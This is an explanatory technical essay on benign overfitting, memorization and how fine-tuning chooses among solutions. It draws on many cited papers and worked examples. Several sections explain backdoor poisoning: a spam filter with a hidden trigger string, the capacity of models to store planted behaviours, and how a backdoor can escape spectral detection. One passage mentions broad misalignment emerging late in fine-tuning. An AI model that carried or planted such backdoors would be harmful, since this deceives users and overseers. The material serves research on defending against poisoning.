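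The proof closest to a language model concerns attention, the operation a transformer uses to weight each token. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, consider inputs with one informative token and a few random ones. After only two steps of gradient descent, the model fits every training label, including the flipped ones, and classifies new inputs almost perfectly. It gives substantial attention to the informative token on correctly labeled training examples, but on mislabeled ones it attends mostly to the random tokens, which identify that particular example. For the minimum-norm solution, Magen and colleagues also prove that overfitting is benign when the signal-to-noise ratio is above roughly 1/√n and harmful when it is below.

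These assumptions are far from the conditions of language model fine-tuning. The theorems of Frei and colleagues and of Magen and colleagues both require the number of input dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of training examples. A model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers would meet that condition for at most 64 examples, even ignoring the extra factors in the theorems. Text also repeats words and constructions from one example to the next, so fine-tuning examples are unlikely to be nearly perpendicular. All of these proofs start from zero or random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that already has elaborate features. The proofs show that benign overfitting is possible outside linear models, but we can't use them to predict whether a particular fine-tuned model will show it.

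### Other optimizers and other norms

Plain gradient descent tends to find solutions with a small sum of squared weights, but other training algorithms can find solutions that are small by other measures. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the theory to these cases. It mainly covers the ℓₚ norms, which raise the absolute value of each weight to the power p, add the results and take the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives the usual norm, p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute values, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute value. In some settings, the widely used algorithm Adam finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

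Barzilai and Shamir prove that benign overfitting is possible for every p above 1 when the inputs have independent coordinates whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution, or rarer. As before, the data must have a few strong directions for the signal and many weak ones for the noise. When p is 2 or more, the number of weak directions has to be much larger than n. When p is below 2, the proof needs many more. With 1,000 examples, it needs well above 32,000 for p = 1.5 and above 10¹⁶ for p = 1.1.

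For p = 1, whether overfitting is benign depends on the distribution of the inputs. Earlier researchers had proved that the minimum-ℓ₁ solution can overfit benignly when the inputs are normally distributed. Barzilai and Shamir constructed a counterexample with the same variances, in which every input coordinate is a fixed number with a random sign. With probability at least one fifth, the excess error is at least the noise variance times log(n)/9, so it grows without limit as data accumulate.

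The counterexample has so many weak coordinates that every possible pattern of signs across the training examples appears in at least one of them. The penalty for fitting the leftover errors then depends only on the largest error, so one extreme error can distort the weights on the strong directions. With normally distributed inputs, the penalty depends instead on the average squared error, as in ordinary regression. The construction needs a number of coordinates exponential in n, so it is more a warning about theory that assumes normal distributions than a likely event in practice.

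The choice of norm also affects how small the weak directions have to be. The earlier example had 1,000 training examples, ten strong directions of variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with a total variance of 10. There, the model keeps 99% of each strong weight under the ℓ₂ norm but would lose most of the signal under the ℓ∞ norm. If the answers have a variance of about 1, Barzilai and Shamir's approximation implies that the weak directions alone can fit all the answers with no weight larger than about 0.04. The solution with the smallest maximum weight therefore keeps the strong weights below about 0.04 too, although their true values would be about 0.3 if the signal were spread evenly over them. The same data can thus be benign for gradient descent and harmful for an algorithm with a different implicit bias.

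### Robustness to random errors and robustness to bad data

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem on benign overfitting assumes that errors in the training data average to zero for any given input, and it measures the average error on new inputs from the same source as those data. It therefore doesn't show that large models can absorb bad data in general, though people sometimes take benign overfitting as evidence that they can.

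Errors in the same direction do not cancel. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, suppose 200 of the 1,000 training answers are wrong by twice the value of the first strong coordinate. If the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, their variance is 0.8 and they add about 0.02 to the test error. If they all have the same sign, the regression fits their average as if it were signal. The weight on that coordinate shifts by 0.4, which adds about 0.17 to the test error. Collecting more data with the same share of wrong answers does not correct the shift.

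Fitted noise does less harm in classification, because a shifted weight often leaves the predicted class unchanged. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds even when an adversary chooses which labels to flip, as long as the fraction flipped is small. But the adversary cannot change the inputs, whereas someone who plants examples in a language model's training data usually writes both the prompt and the response.

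*On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, 2020) studies regression with errors chosen by an adversary. When the norm being minimized favors solutions with a simple structure, such as few nonzero weights, exact fitting does as well in the worst case as the best regularized methods, though larger errors still make it less accurate.

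The harm from fitted noise depends as much on the test inputs as on the training errors. With a noise variance of 0.25, the 1,000 stored errors in the example add up to a weight vector of length 5 in the weak directions. An ordinary new input has a weak part of length about 3.2, but it is nearly perpendicular to that vector, so the stored errors change its prediction by only about 0.05. Altering the input by a length of 1 in exactly the direction of the vector changes the prediction by 5, a hundred times the typical disturbance. Average test error does not measure this sensitivity. A backdoor trigger can exploit the same difference between ordinary inputs and carefully chosen ones.

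Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, prove a similar result for a regression with one informative direction and many irrelevant ones. Average test error can become small well before the model is safe from inputs aligned with the irrelevant part of its weights. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) shows that every method that fits noisy data exactly suffers a serious loss of robustness to altered inputs, and that more data can make the loss worse.

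Ranade and Sahai find instead that more examples eventually reduce this vulnerability, probably because their training labels contain no errors, so extra examples dilute the irrelevant part of the weights. In the example with noisy answers, each new training example adds another error to store, and the length of the stored vector grows in proportion to √n.

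## How spare capacity can store behavior for rare inputs

When a model fits random errors, the altered inputs it gets badly wrong depend on chance. Someone who writes part of the training data can choose both those inputs and what the model does with them.

### A backdoor in an unused direction

A linear spam filter might have two features. The first, x, describes the wording and is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The second, t, is 1 if the message contains an odd string and 0 otherwise. The filter computes the score ax + bt and blocks messages with a positive score. Ordinary messages never contain the string, so fitting them sets a to 1 and leaves b at its starting value of zero.

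An attacker now adds a few spam messages that contain the string and are labeled "legitimate". For these messages, x = 1, t = 1 and the answer is −1. The only weights that fit all the data are a = 1 and b = −2. The filter still scores every ordinary message correctly, but spam with the string gets a score of −1 and passes.

Adding more ordinary messages does not weaken this backdoor, because each example changes b in proportion to its error times its value of t, and t is zero for ordinary messages. Suppose each visit to a poisoned example moves b a tenth of the remaining way to −2, while ordinary messages in between keep a at 1. After seven visits, b is below −1 and the backdoor works, however many ordinary messages came between the visits.

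Correctly labeled messages that contain the string weaken the backdoor. With k poisoned examples and j of these messages, the best-fitting b is −2k/(k + j), so the attack succeeds only if the poisoned examples outnumber the correctly labeled ones.

A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. If its strength is c, then b is −2k/(k + c). Training procedures often average the error over the dataset, which makes c proportional to the number of examples n. With c = n/1,000 and 20 poisoned examples, b is about −1.33 when n is 10,000, and the backdoor works. When n is 100,000, b is about −0.33 and the backdoor fails. In the linear theory, either the number or the share of poisoned examples can therefore matter, depending on whether c grows with n. This is relevant to the finding, covered in a later section, that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor language models trained on very different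 amounts of text.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, extend this reasoning to any task with two classes. They start with a class of classifiers, one of which labels all ordinary data correctly. The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which one can find k separate sets of inputs that meet two conditions:

- Ordinary data have zero probability of falling in any of the sets.
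- For every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier in the class gives the sets those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data.

They prove that a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can reach. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once. The proof assumes that training always finds a classifier with no training errors. The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data.

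For linear classifiers, if ordinary data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, so with 1,000 dimensions and data in 100 of them, an attacker could plant at least 900 separate backdoors. If the unused dimensions far outnumber the used ones, the attacker doesn't need to know which are which, because a random direction lies almost entirely in the unused part.

A class of classifiers can also have no spare capacity. Suppose ordinary inputs fill a convex region without gaps, and each classifier draws a straight boundary through the same fixed point. Any boundary other than the correct one mislabels a wedge of the region, and every such wedge contains some ordinary data. Adding a behavior for rare inputs therefore always changes the answers on some ordinary data.

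A class of models that is more flexible than the task requires can have spare capacity even when the data fill the whole input space. In Manoj and Blum's example, a classifier labels numbers between 0 and 1 and can switch labels more often than the true rule requires. Each extra pair of switches lets it label one point differently from the rule. If the rule needs 2 switches and the classifier can make 102, it can store at least 50 such exceptions.

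Small triggers are harder to store than large ones. If the string in the spam example set t to 0.1 instead of 1, b would have to be −20. Manoj and Blum show that if the trigger is small enough, a learner who limits the size of the weights can't fit the poisoned data, and that this failure reveals the attack. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gradually raised the weight of the poisoned examples while training image classifiers, and found that less regularized classifiers learned the backdoor sooner. With some settings, the backdoor did not work and the classifier was still accurate on clean images.

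### How much room a language model has

Unused directions fully explain the backdoor in the linear filter, but they are only a hypothesis for language models. One part of a language model does behave like the filter. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token it can read, and the error signal reaches that list through the input only when the token appears. A trigger made of a very rare token could therefore have weights that almost no other input uses. But the other layers process every token, and a trigger made of common words activates features that ordinary text also uses. Manoj and Blum's theorems do not give a value of d − s for a transformer.

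Morris and colleagues measured how many bits models store by training them on random tokens. These contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. For example, a sequence of 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities carries 704 bits. If a trained model assigns the sequence a probability that corresponds to 100 bits, it has stored the other 604.

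In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) apply this method to fine-tuning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels instead of random sequences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li for synthetic facts.

| Stored material | Trained parameters | Bits per trained parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | GPT-type models trained from scratch | 3.5 at 16-bit precision, 3.8 at 32-bit | Morris and colleagues |
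| Random tokens | All weights of a small pretrained model | 3.95 | Tan and colleagues |
| Random tokens | LoRA corrections to the same model | 2.0–3.4 | Tan and colleagues |
| Synthetic facts | Transformers | About 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* |
| Random labels | Transformers | 0.78–0.83 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

How much a LoRA correction can store depends on which layers it changes and how long it is trained, as well as on its number of parameters. In Tan and colleagues' small model, corrections to the feed-forward layers held about 1.5 times as much as equally large corrections to the attention layers. In a model with half a billion parameters, they held more than four times as much. Measured storage was 14–34% lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000, so ordinary fine-tuning, which is usually much shorter, probably stores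 less than these figures.

Even so, fine-tuning has plenty of spare capacity. The rank-8 correction described at the start had about 13 million numbers, which at 2 bits each could store 26 million bits. A dataset of 150 exchanges with 500 tokens each contains 75,000 tokens. If every token were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the dataset would carry about 1.3 million bits, a twentieth of what the correction could store.

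Pretraining leaves no idle storage, because the text contains far more than a model can keep. But a backdoor rule like "write nonsense after this string" might take only a few thousand bits, less than a millionth of what a model with 8 billion parameters can store. Total storage is therefore unlikely to limit backdoors.

The training method also affects whether a model stores a rare behavior. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records and trained the same LoRA correction in two ways. When the model learned to imitate the given answers, it stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers among those the model produces, it stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so there was nothing to reward.

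### Why accurate models store rare examples

Limiting what a model can memorize would leave less room for backdoors, but it may also make the model less accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, calls a training example's label memorized if a model predicts it after training on that example but probably wouldn't otherwise. Feldman's argument concerns data made up of many small groups, such as bird species photographed in different conditions.

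In a dataset of n examples, many groups appear only once. Some are so rare that they will hardly ever appear again. Others each make up about 1/n of all inputs, and together they account for a substantial part of test error. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so fitting every such example gives the best accuracy.

Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that fails to fit these examples has a test error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which is about 15% in a task with ten classes. This calculation assumes that knowing one group's label helps little in predicting the others.

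The same argument applies to some wrong labels. When an example is the only one from its group, a model does better on average by fitting its label, provided the label is more likely right than wrong. But if the group has many other examples, they reveal the correct label, and fitting a wrong one can only do harm.

As evidence, Feldman cites results from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. Models trained this way reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% with ordinary training. Private training also adds random noise to the updates, so the loss of memorization may not explain the whole difference. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory extends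 to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorized rare examples also help models handle new combinations of rare features.

Poisoned examples with a trigger look much like one of Feldman's rare groups because they resemble each other, differ from the rest of the data, and have a consistent label. A training procedure that fits rare groups to improve accuracy will tend to fit the poisoned examples as well.

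Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found that rare examples and wrong labels are also hard to separate in adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes. When they randomized 15% of the labels in the MNIST digits, standard training fitted every label, while adversarial training left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of them with randomized labels. Adversarial training still fitted most of the roughly 9,000 randomized labels. In other experiments, adversarially trained models also failed on unusual images with correct labels, and on test images that resembled them. One network's accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 95.3% to 92.8% with mild adversarial training and to 81.6% with a stronger version.

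### Fitted noise, model size and altered inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change that causes a model to make an error. Unlike a backdoor, it does not require poisoned training data, since random label errors can be enough to make a model vulnerable.

Sanyal and colleagues prove that fitting mislabeled examples makes a model vulnerable to adversarial inputs when the data fall into small clusters, each with one correct label. With enough examples, every cluster contains at least one mislabeled example. A model that fits all the labels is wrong at that point, so an adversary can cause an error on any input in the cluster by moving it there. With 100 equally common clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 examples give a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabeled example. The result holds for models of any size that fit all the labels.

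In another experiment, a network was trained to tell noisy copies of one "0" from noisy copies of one "1". As the share of wrong training labels increased over a range, test error stayed near zero, but error on altered images rose sharply. The altered images that the network misclassified clustered around mislabeled training images in its internal features. Early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, far fewer alterations caused errors.

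Hao and Zhang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* for minimum-norm regression under the conditions of the benign overfitting theorem. As the dataset grows, the average error approaches zero, but the error on inputs altered by any fixed distance grows without limit because the model has fitted noise. If the answers contain no noise, the fitted weight vector is never longer than the true one, and the model stays robust.

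These results might suggest using a model too small to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, seem to recommend the opposite. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples of d dimensions to below the noise level, then, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors,

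Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples of d dimensions exactly, but about nd to fit them smoothly. With 1,000 examples of 100 dimensions, a model with 1,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, while 100,000 parameters could bring it down to about 1.

The proof uses a counting argument. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match n labels that are partly random. For a given function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a match is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to fit. The proof requires that smooth functions concentrate in this way on the data, that the labels are noisy, and that the weights are limited in size.

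Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data but call the comparison highly speculative. For MNIST, they estimate that a smooth fit needs 1–10 million parameters, while robust networks in earlier experiments had about 0.2–3 million. For ImageNet, they estimate 10–100 billion, while networks trained on it for robustness at the time had at most about a billion.

Bubeck and Sellke's result is largely compatible with Hao and Zhang's. Bubeck and Sellke prove that a small model cannot fit the data both exactly and smoothly, but they do not prove that training a large model will find a smooth exact fit. In Hao and Zhang's regression, the minimum-norm solution becomes steeper as noisy data accumulate, even with arbitrarily many parameters.

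The spacing of the data also matters. If training examples are far apart, a large model can fit a wrong label with a gentle bump that slightly altered versions of other inputs do not reach. If they are close together, the bump has to be steep. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that for some data, with n examples in d dimensions, the model's Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness) is at least about n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. For a million examples, this lower bound is about 16 in five dimensions but only 1.1 in a hundred.

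A larger model can improve robustness when the examples are well separated and training favors smooth fits. When the data are dense, no model that fits the wrong labels is safe, so it is better to stop training before the model fits them. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping also avoids their lower bound.

Robustness on the training data is not a reliable check of how a model performs on new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with Lipschitz constant L that fits its data exactly has a squared error of at most (Lρ)² on training inputs altered by a distance ρ. On new inputs, the error is at least the noise variance. If L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the squared error is at most 0.01 on the altered training inputs and at least 0.25 on new inputs.

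Smoothness does little to prevent a backdoor with a large trigger. In the spam filter, the string changes t by one unit, so a slope of 2 is enough for the backdoor to work.

### When a backdoor leaves no visible trace

A steep response to the trigger can still give a backdoor away. One way to look for it is to compute how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, and to check whether one direction stands out. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out when this spectral method fails, using kernel regression with a penalty on large weights as a model of very wide networks. Suppose m of the n training examples are nearly identical poisoned ones, and an input's similarity to itself is 1. Then

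change in prediction = attacker's label × similarity × m/(nλ + m)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and "similarity" compares the triggered input with the poisoned examples. The formula has the same form as the one for the spam filter, with c = nλ. For a common kernel whose similarity fades over a distance ℓ, the curvature in the direction of the trigger is

curvature = (r²/ℓ⁴) × (change in prediction)²

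where r is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples. With ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, the similarity is 0.995, so the backdoor has nearly its full effect, but the curvature is only a hundredth of what the same effect would produce at r = 1. The poisoned examples raise a hill in the model's output, and a triggered input near the top of the hill finds almost no slope. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it can't hide a backdoor in this way. The formula omits a further part of the curvature, which vanishes only when the prediction matches the label used to compute the loss.

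Deep networks seem to create these conditions themselves. Granziol poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and compared the network's internal features for different classes. The average clean image of another class was 5.1–6.2 units from the center of the attacker's target class. Adding the trigger reduced that distance to 1.1–1.8. As the share of poisoned images increased, the attack began to succeed before the trigger showed up in the direction of greatest curvature.

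Granziol's proposed defense, input-gradient regularization, adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. In kernel regression it provably reduces the model's effective number of parameters and increases its training error, so some loss of fit is unavoidable. Granziol also tested it on a deep image classifier with 2% of the training images poisoned:

| Penalty strength | Passes over the data | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
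|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 | 80.9% | 82.1% |
| 30,000 | 90 | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 90 | 75.2% | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 450 | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 450 | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack in the shorter runs, but accuracy was almost six percentage points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long recovered about four of those points but also raised attack success to 71%. The result was almost the same as with the medium penalty and 90 passes. Granziol's description of some of these networks as "immune to data poisoning" is therefore too strong.

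## How fine-tuning chooses among solutions that fit the data

A pretrained model can fit a small fine-tuning dataset in countless ways. Some change its behavior only on prompts similar to the training examples, while others change it on almost all prompts. The starting weights and the training procedure determine which solution the model learns.

### The smallest change from the pretrained weights

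In a linear model, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to its starting weights, which in fine-tuning are the pretrained ones. For a single new example with input x and answer y,

new weights = pretrained weights + x × (y − pretrained model's prediction) ÷ |x|²

where |x|² is the sum of the squared features of x. If the pretrained model already gives the right answer, nothing changes. With several examples, the change is a combination of their inputs that makes all the answers match.

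Fine-tuning therefore leaves the pretrained weights unchanged along directions that the new inputs don't contain, just as ordinary messages didn't change the spam filter's weight on the odd string.

Kim and colleagues show that the fine-tuned weights split exactly into two parts. Along the directions that the new inputs span, the new data alone determines the weights. In every other direction, the weights keep their pretrained values, right or wrong. With 1,000 features and 100 new examples, fine-tuning therefore resets 100 directions and leaves 900 unchanged.

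Pretraining on a related task helps if the signal it learned in those 900 directions reduces the error by more than the noise it stored there adds. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, the new task's true weights have a squared length of 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 in both datasets. The pretraining task has 500 examples, and its true weights differ from the new task's by a vector of squared length 0.2. Kim and colleagues' formulas then give an average excess error of 0.93 without pretraining and 0.79 with it. Pretraining reduces the error from missed signal by 0.36 but adds 0.23 from noise in the pretraining data that fine-tuning leaves in place. If the squared length of the difference between the tasks' weights were above about 0.5, pretraining would increase the overall error.

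### Spillover in a model with two features

The smallest change that fits a narrow example is often a broad one. Imagine a model that outputs a score for how bad its advice is. It has a general feature, active whenever a user asks for help, and a narrow feature, active only for questions about code. A training example with flawed code activates the general feature at strength 3 and the narrow one at strength 1, and fitting the example requires raising the score by 1.

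The smallest change raises the general weight by 0.3 and the narrow weight by 0.1, which adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the score. Raising only the narrow weight by 1 would also fit the example, but the squared change would be ten times as large. A question about cooking that activates the general feature at strength 3 now gets a score 0.9 higher, although no training example mentioned cooking.

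If the general feature has strength G and the narrow feature has strength N, the spillover onto other topics is G²/(G² + N²). When both strengths are 1, the spillover is 0.5. Raising N to 3 reduces it to 0.1.

More examples of the same kind do not change this split, because the first one already makes the model fit the rest. The split does change if each example has a narrow feature of its own. The general weight then contributes to fitting all n examples, while each narrow weight helps with only one, and the spillover becomes

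nG²/(nG² + N²)

With strengths of 1 and 3, it rises from 0.1 for one example to 0.53 for ten and 0.94 for 150. A varied dataset can therefore shift a model's general behavior even when each example is mostly about its own details. This calculation assumes that nothing else in the training data opposes the shift. A later section drops that assumption.

### Treating a language model as linear

A language model's output is not a linear function of its weights, but for a small enough change in the weights it is close to one:

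output after fine-tuning ≈ output before + (gradient · change in weights)

The gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in each parameter. It plays the role that input features play in a linear model, so the "strength" of a feature is how strongly the output responds to the corresponding weights. Pretraining determines these strengths.

The overlap between the gradients for two inputs, x and z, is the neural tangent kernel, K(x, z). If fine-tuning on x alone shifts the output at x by 1, it shifts the output at z by K(x, z)/K(x, x). In the example of code and cooking, this ratio is 9/10.

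Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how well this approximation describes real fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, and 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as a blank to fill. For a film review, for instance, the model had to complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression, which used only the gradients of the pretrained model. With 64 examples per class, the results included:

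| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy of kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Kernel regression consistently did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning also behaved roughly as the linear approximation predicts, with gradients that changed little during training. The approximation counted as accurate if it reproduced half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is a lenient standard.

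The phrasing of the task strongly affected how closely kernel regression matched fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues tested six tasks both with a fill-in-the-blank prompt and with a newly trained output layer instead of the blank. Removing the blank widened the gap between the two methods from about 3 percentage points to as much as 16. They also prove that very wide networks behave linearly in fine-tuning if pretraining has already nearly solved the task as phrased, because then little has to change. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, which gave the model little indication of the task.

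The linear account is therefore most plausible when fine-tuning brings out something the model can almost do already. A change of tone or persona may be such a case, but Malladi and colleagues tested only classification, in one fairly small model. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the same approximation to design a fine-tuning method and cites later experiments that support the approximation in pretrained language models.

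The same approach suggests that LoRA and full fine-tuning should choose similar solutions. At the start of training, LoRA uses a random projection of each weight matrix's gradient, and random projections approximately preserve the overlaps between gradients. Malladi and colleagues prove that the kernel is almost the same for both methods if the rank is high enough. Spillover should also be similar, as long as the linear approximation holds.

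### How many directions a task needs

Researchers have also measured how few numbers one can adjust and still fine-tune a model successfully. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) restricted training to d randomly chosen directions in the space of all the weights. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning.

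| Model | Judging whether sentences are paraphrases (about 3,700 examples) | Judging whether questions are duplicates (about 363,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, so 207 is a tiny fraction of them. The threshold makes the numbers look somewhat better than they are, because it is 90% of the whole score, including what a model could get by guessing. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, the restricted version needs only 76.5% to meet it.

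The linear account explains why a few hundred random directions are enough. In this account, training depends on the overlaps between the examples' gradients, and a random projection to 200 dimensions typically preserves these to within about 7% of the product of the gradients' lengths. Training along random directions can therefore approximate training on all the weights.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling as pretraining went on. Intrinsic dimension was generally lower in larger models too, although the models compared also differed in how they were trained.

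Aghajanyan and colleagues derive a version of the classical guarantee that replaces the number of parameters with d, the number of random directions along which the model is trained. The gap between training and test error is then at most about √(d ÷ number of examples). For RoBERTa-Large on the paraphrase task, this is about 0.24, ignoring constant factors, compared with about 310 using the full parameter count. The smaller bound covers only models trained along those d directions, and they say no one has shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

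*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Averaged over six benchmarks, adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting 196 achieved 87%. Larger Qwen models needed fewer numbers to get within 5% of their best performance, while Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models. The paper suggests that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions.

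The training method also matters. On one set of word problems, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% when the model learned to imitate written solutions. This is probably because imitation also makes the model store incidental details of the solutions. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) finds that a task has a lower intrinsic dimension, measured by the size of the LoRA correction, when the model learns from effective step-by-step reasoning.

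These results suggest why a few hundred examples might be enough to change a very large model. In the two-feature example, 90% spillover requires 9N²/G² examples with different narrow features, where N is the strength of each narrow feature and G is the strength of the general one. That is 81 examples if N is 3 and G is 1, but only one if the strengths are reversed. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a larger model needs more examples only if its narrow features are stronger relative to the general one.

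Fine-tuning on n examples can move the weights in only n directions, so a behavior that depends on several unrelated general features needs at least as many examples as features. The number of examples needed may therefore depend on how many directions a behavior involves and how easily the weights move along them. The experiments on intrinsic dimension support this only indirectly, because they hold the dataset fixed and vary the number of adjustable parameters.

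### Where the linear account fails

Not every training algorithm minimizes the sum of squared changes. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. Early in training, this amounts to moving every weight by about the same distance, so a weak feature gets as large a step as a strong one. Other procedures favor solutions that change only a few weights. In the two-feature example, these preferences give different amounts of spillover:

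| Strengths (general, narrow) | Smallest sum of squared changes | Equal change in every weight | Smallest sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel for early training with Adam, but they cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that, in general, no kernel describes the later stages. In their experiments with prompts, accuracy with Adam and with ordinary gradient descent differed by at most 4 percentage points. This comparison covers only the task the models were trained on, so it doesn't show whether the spillover was also similar.

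A large learning rate can also make the approximation inaccurate. On the news-topic task, kernel regression did well, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suspect that small steps could have solved the task, but that the learning rate with the best accuracy was too high for the approximation to hold.

Longer training gives the weights more time to move away from their starting point. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) limit this movement by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They prove an upper bound on the distance, and with the penalty this bound stops growing as training continues. Their bound on the gap between the real model and its linear approximation still grows, so it is of little use for very long runs.

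When RoBERTa-base was fine-tuned with LoRA to judge film reviews, the strongest penalty reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.29 and the output gap from 2.79 to 1.71, but it also reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. Weak penalties did not help, and one increased the gap to 3.40. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues describe a gap that shrinks as the penalty grows, but on this task that was true only for fairly strong penalties.

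Training can also change which solution a model has after its training error is close to zero. In grokking, a network fits its training data but does badly on new inputs for a long time, until its test error suddenly drops. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version for noise-free regression with far more features than examples, where only a few features matter. It uses a family of norms that blend the sum of absolute weights with the largest absolute weight. A slight change in the blend moves the solution from recovering the true weights exactly to being no better than predicting zero, while training error stays near zero. Low training loss is therefore poor evidence of which solution a long fine-tuning run has reached.

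The linear account also does not easily explain the timing of spillover. In the two-feature example, the shift on other topics is a fixed share of the shift on the training examples from the first step. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, saw broad misalignment emerge only late in fine-tuning. A linear model could still produce this pattern if harmful answers appeared only once an underlying score passed a threshold. Otherwise, the late emergence suggests that the features themselves change during training.

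### How pretraining makes some directions easier to move

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study diagonal linear networks, whose features change but which are simple enough to solve exactly. Each weight in the resulting linear model is the product of a first-layer number and a second-layer number, minus the product of a second such pair, which allows negative weights. When the first-layer number is large, a small change in the second-layer number changes the product a lot. Pretraining enlarges the numbers in the directions it uses, so the weights in those directions become easier to change during fine-tuning.

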